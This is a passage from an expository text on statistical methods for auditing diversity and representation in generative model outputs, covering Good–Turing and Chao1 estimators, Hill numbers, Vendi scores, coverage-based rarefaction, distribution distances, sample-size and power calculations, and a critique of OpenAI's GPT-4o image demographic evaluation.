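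In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) replace the hand-drawn curve with a fitted distribution. Their method finds the distribution of expected counts λ that makes the observed counts most likely, then estimates each kind's probability from it. They prove that the method's excess error over an ideal estimator that knows the true probabilities, but not which kind each belongs to, shrinks roughly as *n*^(−2/3), the best possible rate. A common version of Good–Turing, which uses raw frequencies for the common kinds, cannot do better than roughly *n*^(−1/2). The new method also did better in tests on English texts and census surnames. It is useful to an auditor who wants the representation ratio of one particular rare kind, but it doesn't replace *f*₁/*n* as an estimate of the missing mass.

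In very small samples, the problem is chance variation in the singleton count. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) move the estimated missing mass towards 50%, and adjust it more strongly when singletons dominate the sample. In 360 experiments on artificial distributions, Shakespeare and Google's word counts, the correction gave steadier results when samples were small and many kinds were rare. On the artificial distributions, though, its missing-mass estimates were about as good as those from plain Good–Turing.

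Their worked example asks a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers form six clusters, three of them singletons, so *f*₁/*n* is 20%. The correction gives 20.4%, and the reference value is 21%. Much of this agreement is luck, because Chang and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from zero to about 55%.

### Independent outputs and fixed settings

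All these estimates assume that later material will resemble the sample. Efron and Thisted remark that they would not expect their forecast to hold if the newly discovered Shakespeare turned out to be business letters. For a generative model, this means keeping the prompt, model version and sampling settings the same and generating each output in a fresh session. If earlier answers remain in the model's context, it may repeat them less often, which adds singletons and inflates every estimate. Labelling errors that create false singletons also inflate the estimates.

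Spangher and colleagues collected their instructions in groups, each from a differently framed request. In such a sequence, *f*₁/*n* can rise as the sample grows, because each new group introduces many new kinds at once. So they averaged the curves over 150 random orderings. This smooths the curve, but the result still describes only that particular mixture of requests.

Auditors often ask a model for lists to save money, but the items within a list are not independent. Eriksson compares the lists to random packs of trading cards in which the cards are chosen to go together. Auditors can instead count each kind once per list and treat the lists as the independent units. Dividing the number of kinds found in exactly one list by the number of lists then estimates how many new kinds the next list will contain. Eriksson shows that the unsmoothed forecast keeps its accuracy when list length is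 bounded, but nobody has yet worked out proper prediction intervals for this case.

### The birthday-paradox test of image generators

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) made an early attempt to measure how many different images a model can produce, using repeated images instead of singletons. They studied generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators, in which one network learns to make images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a model can produce *N* equally likely images, a sample of about √*N* is likely to contain duplicates. Arora and Zhang therefore generated a batch of faces, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye to see whether any showed the same face.

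Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a well-known model, contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring 400 gives an estimate of about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training set. The exact calculation for equally likely faces gives about 115,000. A model called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not match their nearest training photographs, so the models were not simply copying. Another model, which generated small pictures of cars and frogs, produced duplicates in batches of only 50.

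The test's weakness is its assumption that all images are equally likely, as the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. Arora and Zhang themselves note that a model that produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise endlessly varied would probably repeat itself within 20 samples. They argue that such a model would be defective anyway. But early duplicates show only that some images are too common. They are poor evidence about how many rare images exist, which is what matters for measuring under-sampling.

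### How many theorems does a model know?

The largest application to language models is the theorem-count study by Li and colleagues. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases, at temperature 1 without top-p. After removing invalid names and merging synonyms, they used the smoothed estimator to forecast the new names in a hundred times as many queries. These are the results for five of the models, counting only theorems with "theorem" in the name:

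| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that accounting for unseen items can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but 4o has the higher estimated total, which they think fits its larger training corpus. This reversal is less secure than it looks because ChatGPT-3.5 had more theorems at every frequency, including singletons. The result therefore depends on how steeply the counts fall off and on the estimator's alternating weights.

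The published totals also rely on a much longer forecast than the checks support. Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data, and the forecasts were accurate up to *t* = 3, but the totals use *t* = 100. They chose this value because the estimates level off at around *t* = 80. With *k* fixed, however, the formula would level off even if a model could produce an unlimited number of different theorems. At *k* = 8, the value that suited most models, the weight on each singleton is 7.57 at *t* = 80 and 7.65 at *t* = 100, and it can never exceed 8.

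The totals also depend as much on the prompt and settings as on the model. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 or adding top-p reduced both the observed and the estimated numbers, while clearer instructions and longer lists raised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named only 120 theorems in 30,000 lists, but a model may well be able to explain theorems that it never lists. The study measured the range of names a model lists, which is a poor test of knowledge but the right quantity for studying under-sampling.

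### Estimates from ten answers

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) estimate richness from only about ten answers to a factual question. Richness here is the number of distinct meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size. It helps to flag errors because a model that gives many different answers to the same question is probably unsure. Chao1 is of little use here because samples this small often have no doubletons, and the formula then divides by zero.

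McCabe and colleagues first divide the number of meanings seen by the estimated sample coverage, which gives *Sn*/(*n* − *f*₁). If ten answers contain four meanings, two of them singletons, the estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5. This assumes that the share of meanings seen equals the share of probability seen, which is exactly right only if all meanings are equally likely. For the story heroes, it would give 71 occupations, while Chao1 gives 105. It also fails when all ten answers differ. McCabe and colleagues compute a second estimate from how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other, which gives a count of clusters that need not be a whole number. They use the second estimate when all the answers differ and the larger of the two otherwise.

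The method was tested on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and on four sets of questions. The target was the semantic entropy of 100 answers per question, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over meanings. An estimate from ten answers is too low if it ignores the unseen meanings. Correcting for them reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, for example, the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.79 to 0.69. Using the estimated number of meanings was also one of the best of the methods compared for detecting wrong answers.

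Ten answers are enough to show that a model is unsure, but not to find rare kinds. A kind with a 2% share has only an 18% chance of appearing among them.

### A model's repertoire and the world's

Every estimate in this section describes the process that produced the sample. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 times for a dream job, its answers formed only three kinds. At most three of these can be singletons, so the estimated missing mass is no more than 0.3%. Sample coverage is therefore nearly perfect for this model and prompt, even though the answers leave out almost all the jobs that people dream of.

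Moss and colleagues' composer database shows the same effect without any model. The full database lists 48,524 composers, and Chao1 estimates a total of at least 78,432. The estimate from the ten largest libraries alone is 32,989, far below the number of composers already on record. Big libraries don't hold a random selection of all composers, and no calculation on their holdings can recover the ones that only small institutions keep.

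An auditor can detect a shortfall only by analyzing a human sample in the same way. Suppose 200 people are asked for a hero's occupation, and the auditor sorts their answers by the same rule. They name 120 occupations, 80 of them once and 20 twice. The estimated missing mass is 40%, compared with 15% for the model. The standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the model's narrower range.

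The richness estimates, at least 280 for people and at least 105 for the model, are less conclusive. Both are lower bounds, so the model's true total could be higher than people's if it has a long tail of very rare answers. It is safer to compare what the samples contain, after adjusting them to equal size or equal sample coverage. Even then, the comparison cannot show which occupations the model leaves out.

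## How are richness and evenness compared between models?

Two models can produce the same kinds of output and still differ greatly in how often the rarer kinds appear. Leinster (2020) illustrates such unevenness with great apes in *Entropy and diversity*. There are eight species, but 99.99% of all great apes are human. Whether great apes count as eight species or effectively one depends on how much weight the rare species get. Ecologists set that weight explicitly with a family of measures called Hill numbers.

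### Hill numbers

A Hill number is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same score as the kinds actually present. To derive it, raise each kind's share *p* to some power *q* and add up the results. If there are *x* equally common kinds, each has a share of 1/*x*, and the sum is *x* · (1/*x*)^*q* = *x*^(1 − *q*). Raising this to the power 1/(1 − *q*) gives back *x*. The same steps applied to unequal shares give the Hill number of order *q*, which Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, write as

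*D* = (Σ *p*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

Three orders are in common use:

- At order 0, every kind contributes 1 to the sum however rare it is, so the Hill number is the richness.
- At order 1, the formula divides by zero, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Each kind counts in proportion to its share.
- At order 2, the sum Σ *p*² is the chance that two outputs drawn at random are of the same kind, and the Hill number is 1 divided by that chance. Common kinds dominate it.

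Suppose that two models each produce four kinds of output, in these shares:

| | Shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5% | Shares of 85, 12, 2.9 and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Order 1 | 3.13 | 1.65 |
| Order 2 | 2.74 | 1.36 |

Both models have the same richness, although the two rarest kinds make up 20% of the first model's outputs and only 3% of the second's. Orders 1 and 2 differ between the models, but mainly because one kind has grown to 85% of the second model's outputs. If the second model stopped producing its rarest kind, order 1 would only fall from 1.65 to 1.64 and order 2 from 1.36 to 1.35, while richness would fall from 4 to 3. Chao and colleagues recommend reporting at least richness and orders 1 and 2.

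The choice of order can also reverse a ranking. A model that produces three kinds equally often scores 3 at every order, so it is less diverse than the second model at order 0 and much more diverse at orders 1 and 2. Leinster treats *q* as a viewpoint and considers no single value right for every purpose.

Hill numbers can sensibly be compared as ratios. If two models have no kinds in common and each scores 10, an equal mixture of their outputs scores 20. Shannon entropy lacks this property, since mixing the outputs raises it by ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever it was before.

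### An evenness index

An evenness index tries to separate the balance of the shares from the number of kinds. The usual one is Pielou's *J*, which *Recurrent patterns of microdiversity in a temperate coastal marine environment*, a study of microbes, gives as

*J* = *H* / ln *S*

Here *S* is the number of kinds and *H* is normally the Shannon entropy. *H* reaches its maximum, ln *S*, when all kinds are equally common, and the index is then 1. The index is 0.82 for the first model above and 0.36 for the second.

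The weakness of *J* is that it depends on *S*. A sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of missing the second model's rarest kind. If that happens, the divisor falls from ln 4 to ln 3 and *J* rises from 0.36 to about 0.45. A model that never produced the fourth kind would get the same higher score, so losing a rare kind can make a model appear more even. An auditor who reports *J* should therefore report richness next to it.

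### Which orders can a sample estimate?

Richness is the order most sensitive to rare kinds, but it is the hardest to estimate because a sample cannot rule out a vast number of extremely rare ones. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) showed that a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria was equally consistent with 10,000 species and with a million.

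Rankings by estimated richness can also be wrong. In one simulation by Haegeman and colleagues, one community had a twentieth as many species as another, but Chao1 estimated that it had almost ten times as many. The community with fewer species had more moderately rare ones, which show up in samples, and far fewer extremely rare ones, which don't. Haegeman and colleagues recommend Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 instead, because samples contain enough information to estimate them well.

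The order-2 number is especially easy to estimate because the share of matching pairs in a sample is an unbiased estimate of Σ *p*². Among the 200 story heroes in the earlier example, 740 of the 19,900 pairs have the same occupation, or 3.7%. The order-2 number is therefore about 27, although the sample contains 60 occupations and Chao1 estimates a total of at least 105.

Measuring under-sampling involves a trade-off, because the orders of diversity that can be estimated reliably from a sample give the least weight to rare kinds. A partial solution is to compare how many kinds appear under matched conditions, without estimating each model's total richness.

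### Equal sample sizes and equal coverage

The obvious way to match conditions is to compare samples of equal size. If one sample is larger, the auditor can calculate how many kinds a random part of it would contain. With *f*ₖ for the number of kinds seen *k* times, and C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, a random *m* of the *n* outputs are expected to contain

Σ *f*ₖ [1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)]

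kinds. The fraction is the chance that all *k* outputs of a given kind fall outside the chosen part. Cutting the 200 story heroes to 100 in this way leaves about 42 of the 60 occupations.

Comparing samples of equal size understates how much richer the more diverse model is. Suppose model A produces 100 kinds of output and model B produces 200, each with all its kinds equally likely. Samples of 100 outputs from each would contain, on average, about 63 of A's kinds and 79 of B's, so B would appear only 1.24 times as rich as A, although it is twice as rich. The samples would cover about 63% of A's output distribution and 39% of B's.

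Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, therefore compare samples at equal sample coverage. Model B needs about 200 outputs to reach 63%, and those are expected to contain 127 kinds, which is twice A's number, as it should be. In practice the coverage has to come from the sample itself, and their estimate is

sample coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) · (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

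This is the Good–Turing estimate with a small correction that matters little in large samples. For the story heroes, the estimate is 85% with or without it. The auditor then cuts down each of the other samples until its coverage matches that of the sample with the lowest coverage.

Chao and Jost demonstrate the difference with beetles from two tropical sites, one in old forest and one in regrowth:

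| Comparison | Species in old growth | Species in second growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught (237 and 976) | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 each) | 112 | 70 | 1.60 |
| Equal coverage (65%) | 112 | 31 | 3.58 |

In samples of equal size, the old forest has more beetle species than the regrowth. The gap is much larger at equal coverage, because only 56 beetles from the regrowth are enough to reach 65% coverage. The regrowth has the higher raw species count only because the collectors caught four times as many beetles there.

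Matching coverage here means discarding 920 of the 976 beetles. It can also leave out most of the tail, because a small missing mass may contain many kinds, as with Shakespeare's vocabulary. Two models could match at 95% coverage and differ completely in the rare outputs beyond it.

### Claims from 27 language models

Wright and colleagues applied these methods to factual claims. They chose 155 topics, which included general subjects such as free speech and nuclear weapons as well as public figures and historical events from 12 countries. They combined each topic with 200 request templates, such as a request for an essay, and gave the resulting prompts to 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. Each model answered each prompt once unaided and once with retrieval, in which software adds passages from relevant web pages to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses.

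A language model then split the responses into 70 million claims, which the researchers clustered by mutual entailment. For each topic, they cut the samples to the lowest coverage any model had reached and calculated the order-1 Hill number. As a baseline, they processed the top 40 Google results for each topic in the same way.

Diversity rose from one release to the next in every family except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. But no model matched the search baseline. The web pages averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, about 19% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples, and the researchers could not reduce the models' samples to the same coverage.

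Regression models gave these estimates for the other factors:

| Comparison | Starting level | Change in effective claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding retrieval | 940 (memory only) | +657 |
| Small models, up to 8 billion parameters | 910 (medium models) | +219 |
| Large models, 27 billion parameters or more | 910 (medium models) | −186 |

The gain from retrieval partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers shuffled the order of relevant passages so that the model saw varying material, and a system that always supplied the same passages might gain less. The gain was also larger for topics where the web pages were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics.

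Wright and colleagues suspect that large models score lower because they memorize more, which concentrates their answers. Errors could also explain the difference, because small models tend to make more mistakes, and mistakes inflate the number of kinds, as false theorems do. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The rise over time is also open to doubt, but less so, because a spurious rise would require newer models to invent more claims or to phrase the same claims in ways that the clustering fails to match.

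The results also depend on what the researchers measured. When they used the average similarity of whole responses, most of the rise over time disappeared, and so did the effects of retrieval and size. They prefer counting claims because embeddings are poor at distinguishing facts. A sentence naming Claude Shannon as the father of information theory and a sentence denying it had a similarity of 0.94. This is a good reason to trust the claim counts more, but the rise they show is in the range of facts that models mention, and the models' essays may be as alike as ever in other ways. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the study also doesn't show whether the trend has continued in models released since.

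### Scores that allow for similarity

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as completely different. Stories about a clockmaker and a watchmaker count as two kinds, exactly like stories about a clockmaker and a shark. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid sorting outputs into kinds at all. The user supplies a function that rates the similarity of any two outputs, with 1 for identical ones and 0 for completely different ones. The ratings for *n* outputs form a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues, which describe how its contents spread over independent directions, gives *n* numbers that add up to 1. (The similarity function must be one that never produces negative eigenvalues.) The Vendi score is the order-1 Hill number with these eigenvalues in place of the shares:

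Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two outputs with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The score is 2 when *s* = 0, 1.75 when *s* = 0.5, 1.38 when *s* = 0.8, and 1 when the outputs are identical. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that if outputs of the same kind are identical and outputs of different kinds have similarity 0, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the kinds' shares. The Vendi score is then an ordinary Hill number.

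Average dissimilarity is a simpler measure, but it can miss duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, and one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules mostly had little in common, but they included clusters of exact or near copies.

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula. In an example with four classes of very unequal size, the order-1 score was about 3 because the rarest class barely affected it, while lower-order scores came closer to 4. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplicates. Low orders are the natural choice for rare outputs, although Haegeman and colleagues' results suggest that they also need the largest samples.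 An order-2 version, the RKE score, is 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs.

Every such score depends on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng scored small ImageNet photographs at 44, and a later study with a different function scored ImageNet at 2,534. Scores are comparable only when they use the same function and the same number of outputs. Random noise can also score very high, so the quality of the outputs needs a separate check.

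A low Vendi score can reflect ambiguous images as well as uneven shares. In one experiment, two image generators produced pictures of three handwritten digits, which allow 1,000 combinations. Both produced all 1,000, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the original pictures. Some combinations appeared more often than others, but this explains only part of the gap. The similarity function used a classifier's probabilities for each combination, so pictures of two different combinations could count as similar only if the classifier spread its probability over several combinations. The rest of the gap therefore reflects ambiguous digits, which are a fault in quality more than a lack of variety.

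### Generated images and real ones

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compared the Vendi scores of generated and real images. They used existing image generators, mostly published between 2018 and 2023, and the kinds of photograph on which these had been trained. Real images scored higher in every case:

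| Images | Real | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 2,534 | 2,280 | 1,655 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 | 153 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 | 197 |

The best model reached 90% of the real images' score for objects and 67% for faces. Across four embeddings, the real images always scored at least as high as the generated ones. Friedman and Dieng had likewise found no image model that matched its training data.

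Farnia and colleagues also prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. When each of *n* + 1 outputs is left out in turn, the average of the resulting similarity structures equals the structure of the full set. The entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies, so the full set scores at least as high as its parts do on average. For real images, the score was still rising at 20,000, the most the researchers could compute. They compared real and generated images at equal sample sizes, which tends to favour the less diverse side, so the true gap may well be wider than the table suggests.

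One proposed cause is finite training data. A training set is less diverse than the population it comes from, so a model that imitates the set would also be less diverse than the population. The supporting evidence is that one generator, StyleGAN-XL, scored 2,203 when trained on all of ImageNet, 1,432 when trained on half of it and 255 when trained on a tenth.

Most of a drop that steep must come from what the generator does when it has fewer examples to learn from, not from a less diverse training set. A tenth of ImageNet is about 100,000 photographs, and a random 20,000 of those would score about as high as a random 20,000 from the whole collection. Farnia and colleagues observe that even a model overfitted to a small training set does not reproduce enough of it to match its diversity.

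### Who is missing?

None of these measures uses the names of the kinds. Pasarkar and Dieng list this among the axioms for a diversity measure, which should not change when someone lists the species in a different order. The axiom is reasonable for measuring diversity, but it means that two groups can swap shares without changing any Hill number, as in the earlier example of a population divided among four kinds. A score can even rise while a rare group shrinks. Suppose that a model writes stories about people from a country with four regions:

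| | Population | Model |
|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 34% |
| South | 30% | 33% |
| East | 15% | 32% |
| West | 5% | 1% |
| Order 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Order 1 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| Order 2 | 2.74 | 3.06 |

The model scores slightly higher than the population at order 1 and clearly higher at order 2, even though the west's share of the model's outputs is only a fifth of its share of the population.

A Vendi score can change when two groups swap shares, if one of them resembles the remaining groups more than the other does. But because the score is a single number, it cannot show which group shrank.

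To find out whose knowledge the models repeat, Wright and colleagues labelled the claims that models made from memory by matching them against Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, for topics from eight countries. For five of the countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local one, and for none were they significantly less diverse. The models answered in English, so the result could differ for people who ask in their own language.

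## How is a shortfall against a reference distribution tested?

In the example of the four regions, the diversity scores rose even though stories about the west had almost disappeared. An auditor who uses the labels sees the problem at once, because each region gets its own representation ratio:

| | Population | Model | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| South | 30% | 33% | 1.10 |
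| East | 15% | 32% | 2.13 |
| West | 5% | 1% | 0.20 |

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison for race in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They classify the people in generated images by race and compare each group's share with public statistics for the place, occupation or surname in the prompt. Three models and a total of 150 places, occupations and surnames give 450 sets of shares. Auditors with this many results usually want a summary number as well.

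### Distances between distributions

The simplest summary is the total variation distance:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is a kind's share in the reference distribution and *q* is its share of the outputs. For the regions, the differences are 16, 3, 17 and 4 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no kinds in common.

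*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), a study of invented people who stand in for survey respondents, explains how to interpret the distance. At a distance of 0.20, no combination of categories can be off by more than 20 percentage points. The worst case combines all the over-represented categories, here the south and east, which have 65% of the stories and 45% of the population. The study also converts the distance into the size of a random survey with an equally large margin of error, which for 0.20 is 24 people.

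The Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). The older measure becomes infinite if any kind in the reference is absent from the sample, even when the sample missed it by chance. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

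With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1, and for the regions it is 0.045. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which compared faces from eight image models with the world population, shows why it helps to compare each distribution with the average of the two. For the ages of faces from one model, Flux, the 95% interval for the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.70 to 4.44, probably because some resampled data sets had almost nobody in one age group. The interval for the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.11 to 0.13.

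Neither distance is much use for finding a small group that has vanished. Suppose a population has three groups, and model A never shows the smallest, while model B shows it at the right rate but gets the other two wrong:

| | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | | |
| Model A | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
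| Model B | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.007 |

Model B is ten times worse by total variation, because the other model's loss of a 1% group moves only one percentage point of probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive to the missing group and gives the two models similar values, but both values look almost perfect on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sampling error makes this worse. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, a model that matched the reference exactly would have an average total variation distance of about 0.014 by chance alone. Model A, which never produces the group, would average about 0.018. The two ranges overlap so much that the distance can't distinguish the models. Counting the group directly can, because a matching model would produce about 10 cases in the sample and would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing none.

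An auditor needs a baseline to judge whether a distance is large. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how language models and people labelled passages from speeches. The total variation distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49, slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of the human annotators. A randomized baseline scored 0.75.

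### How many outputs does a test need?

If *n* independent outputs contain no example of a kind, the auditor can still put an upper limit on its share, *q*. The chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% confidence limit of approximately 3/*n*, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize clinical trials, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove there is none. If a generative model produces no cases in a thousand outputs, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the reference share is 2%, the representation ratio is then below 0.15.

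Estimating a share takes more data than noticing that a kind is missing. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence, the required sample is about

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*)/*d*²

Estimating a 2% share to within one percentage point requires about 750 outputs. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a similar calculation from Swedish hospitals, where researchers expected preventable harm in 5% of admissions and chose 2,000 records to measure it to within one point. But one point is a wide margin for rare kinds. If the reference share is 2%, an estimate of 2% would be compatible with a true share from 1% to 3%, and so with a representation ratio from 0.5 to 1.5.

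To test for a shortfall, the auditor also has to choose the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Let *p* be the reference share and *q* the model's true share. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

*n* = [1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

For *p* = 2% and *q* = 1%, this gives about 1,300 outputs, in which a matching model would produce 26 cases on average and the under-sampling model 13. Comparing two models takes more, because both shares are uncertain:

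| Aim | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| See a 2% kind at least once, with 95% probability | 149 |
| Estimate a 2% share to within one point | 750 |
| Tell a 1% share from a known reference share of 2% | 1,300 |
| Tell a 1% share in one model from 2% in another | 2,300 from each |
| Estimate a 2% share to within half a point | 3,000 |

These figures assume perfect labels, and a classifier's false positives raise them considerably. They also assume independent outputs for one prompt. Many audits instead generate a few outputs for each of many prompts and treat them as one large sample. If 50 prompts get 20 pictures each, and the pictures for any one prompt always show the same gender, the 1,000 pictures contain no more information about gender than 50 pictures would, one per prompt.

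The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters when computing confidence intervals. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of image generators that had been modified to run faster, used 48 objects in its prompts and resampled the objects, so that repeated pictures of one object didn't count as separate evidence. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) did the same with repeated edits of a photograph, noting that treating them as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

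### Many groups and many prompts

An audit of 20 groups under 50 prompts involves 1,000 tests. At the 5% level, about 50 of them would be significant even if the model matched the reference everywhere. Correcting for multiple testing therefore matters a great deal when an audit tests hundreds of combinations and reports the few that stand out. The study of faces from eight models ran only 24 tests, covering gender, race and age for each model. Without any correction, 23 were significant, and the correction hardly matters there because chance would produce only about one.

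The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test needs more outputs to detect the same shortfall. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 1,300 outputs without the correction, about 2,600 with 20 tests, and about 4,200 with 1,000 tests.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) instead describes testing whether the largest gap across a collection of groups exceeds an agreed limit. This avoids running many separate tests. But if the gap is measured in percentage points, a group that makes up 1% of the reference distribution and is missing from the outputs has a gap of only one point, and a larger group will usually have the largest gap.

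Pooling the prompts also reduces the number of tests, but it can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose 85% of nurses and 15% of engineers are women, and a model draws 100 nurses, all women, and 100 engineers, all men. Women make up half of both the pooled pictures and the pooled reference, so the distance is zero even though the model drew no male nurses or female engineers.

Computing a distance for each prompt and then averaging would reveal both errors if each prompt has enough outputs. With only 20 outputs per prompt, a model that matched the reference perfectly would still, by chance, have an average distance of about 0.06 in this example.

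### OpenAI's test of image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test of this kind. OpenAI published it in March 2025 with the image generator built into GPT-4o, which it compared with the older DALL·E 3. The prompts left demographics open. Some asked for an individual, such as a doctor, and others for a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI reported three results for gender, race and skin tone:

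- The class distribution gives each category's share over the whole set of prompts.
- The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is the share of prompts that produced more than one category in 20 resamples.
- The entropy score measures how balanced the categories are, from 0 if only one appears to 1 if all are equally common.

For prompts about individuals, the results changed as follows from DALL·E 3 to 4o image generation:

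| Attribute | Largest category | Entropy | Heterogeneous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, 86% → 79% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 35% → 46% |
| Race | White, 90% → 67% | 0.13 → 0.36 | 52% → 85% |
| Skin tone | Light, 90% → 59% | 0.18 → 0.50 | 61% → 96% |

The pooled gender split of 79% men and 21% women does not show how often individual prompts gave only one gender. More than half of the prompts gave the same gender all 20 times, so only 46% were heterogeneous, and the entropy score was 0.27. If every prompt had produced the pooled split, about 99% would have been heterogeneous and the entropy score would have been about 0.7. OpenAI says that pooled shares are hard to interpret and expects the heterogeneity and entropy figures to be more useful.

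The frequency of heterogeneous outputs also has a weakness, because a prompt counts as heterogeneous if just one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest. Razzaghi (2002), in *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, tabulates the chance of finding no case in a small sample, which is 36% for 20 draws and a 5% share. A prompt that shows one group 95% of the time and another 5% of the time will therefore count as heterogeneous 64% of the time. This rises to 88% with a 10% minority and 99% with a 20% minority. OpenAI would have found its 96% score for skin tone if every prompt had shown its most common skin tone in 85% of the pictures. For prompts about groups of people, 4o scored 100% on all three attributes, so a later model could not score higher even if its shares improved.

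A model can also score high when a group is absent. In 4o's pictures of individuals, the Southeast Asian and very dark-skinned categories each had a share of 0% after rounding. The East Asian share fell from 7% in the older model to 2% in 4o for pictures of individuals, and from 13% to 4% for pictures of groups, even though both summary scores for race improved. Whether 2% is too low depends on the reference distribution, and OpenAI didn't use one.

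OpenAI wrote that its data don't suggest "a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of characteristics. It expected that its choices might not match the population of any particular region, and an eventual goal was to produce pictures better suited to the user's location. But the entropy score is highest when the shares are equal, and OpenAI planned to use increases in the score as a key measure of progress on gender. If 90% of people in an occupation are men, a model that matches this share scores 0.47, and any further increase moves it away from the real proportions.

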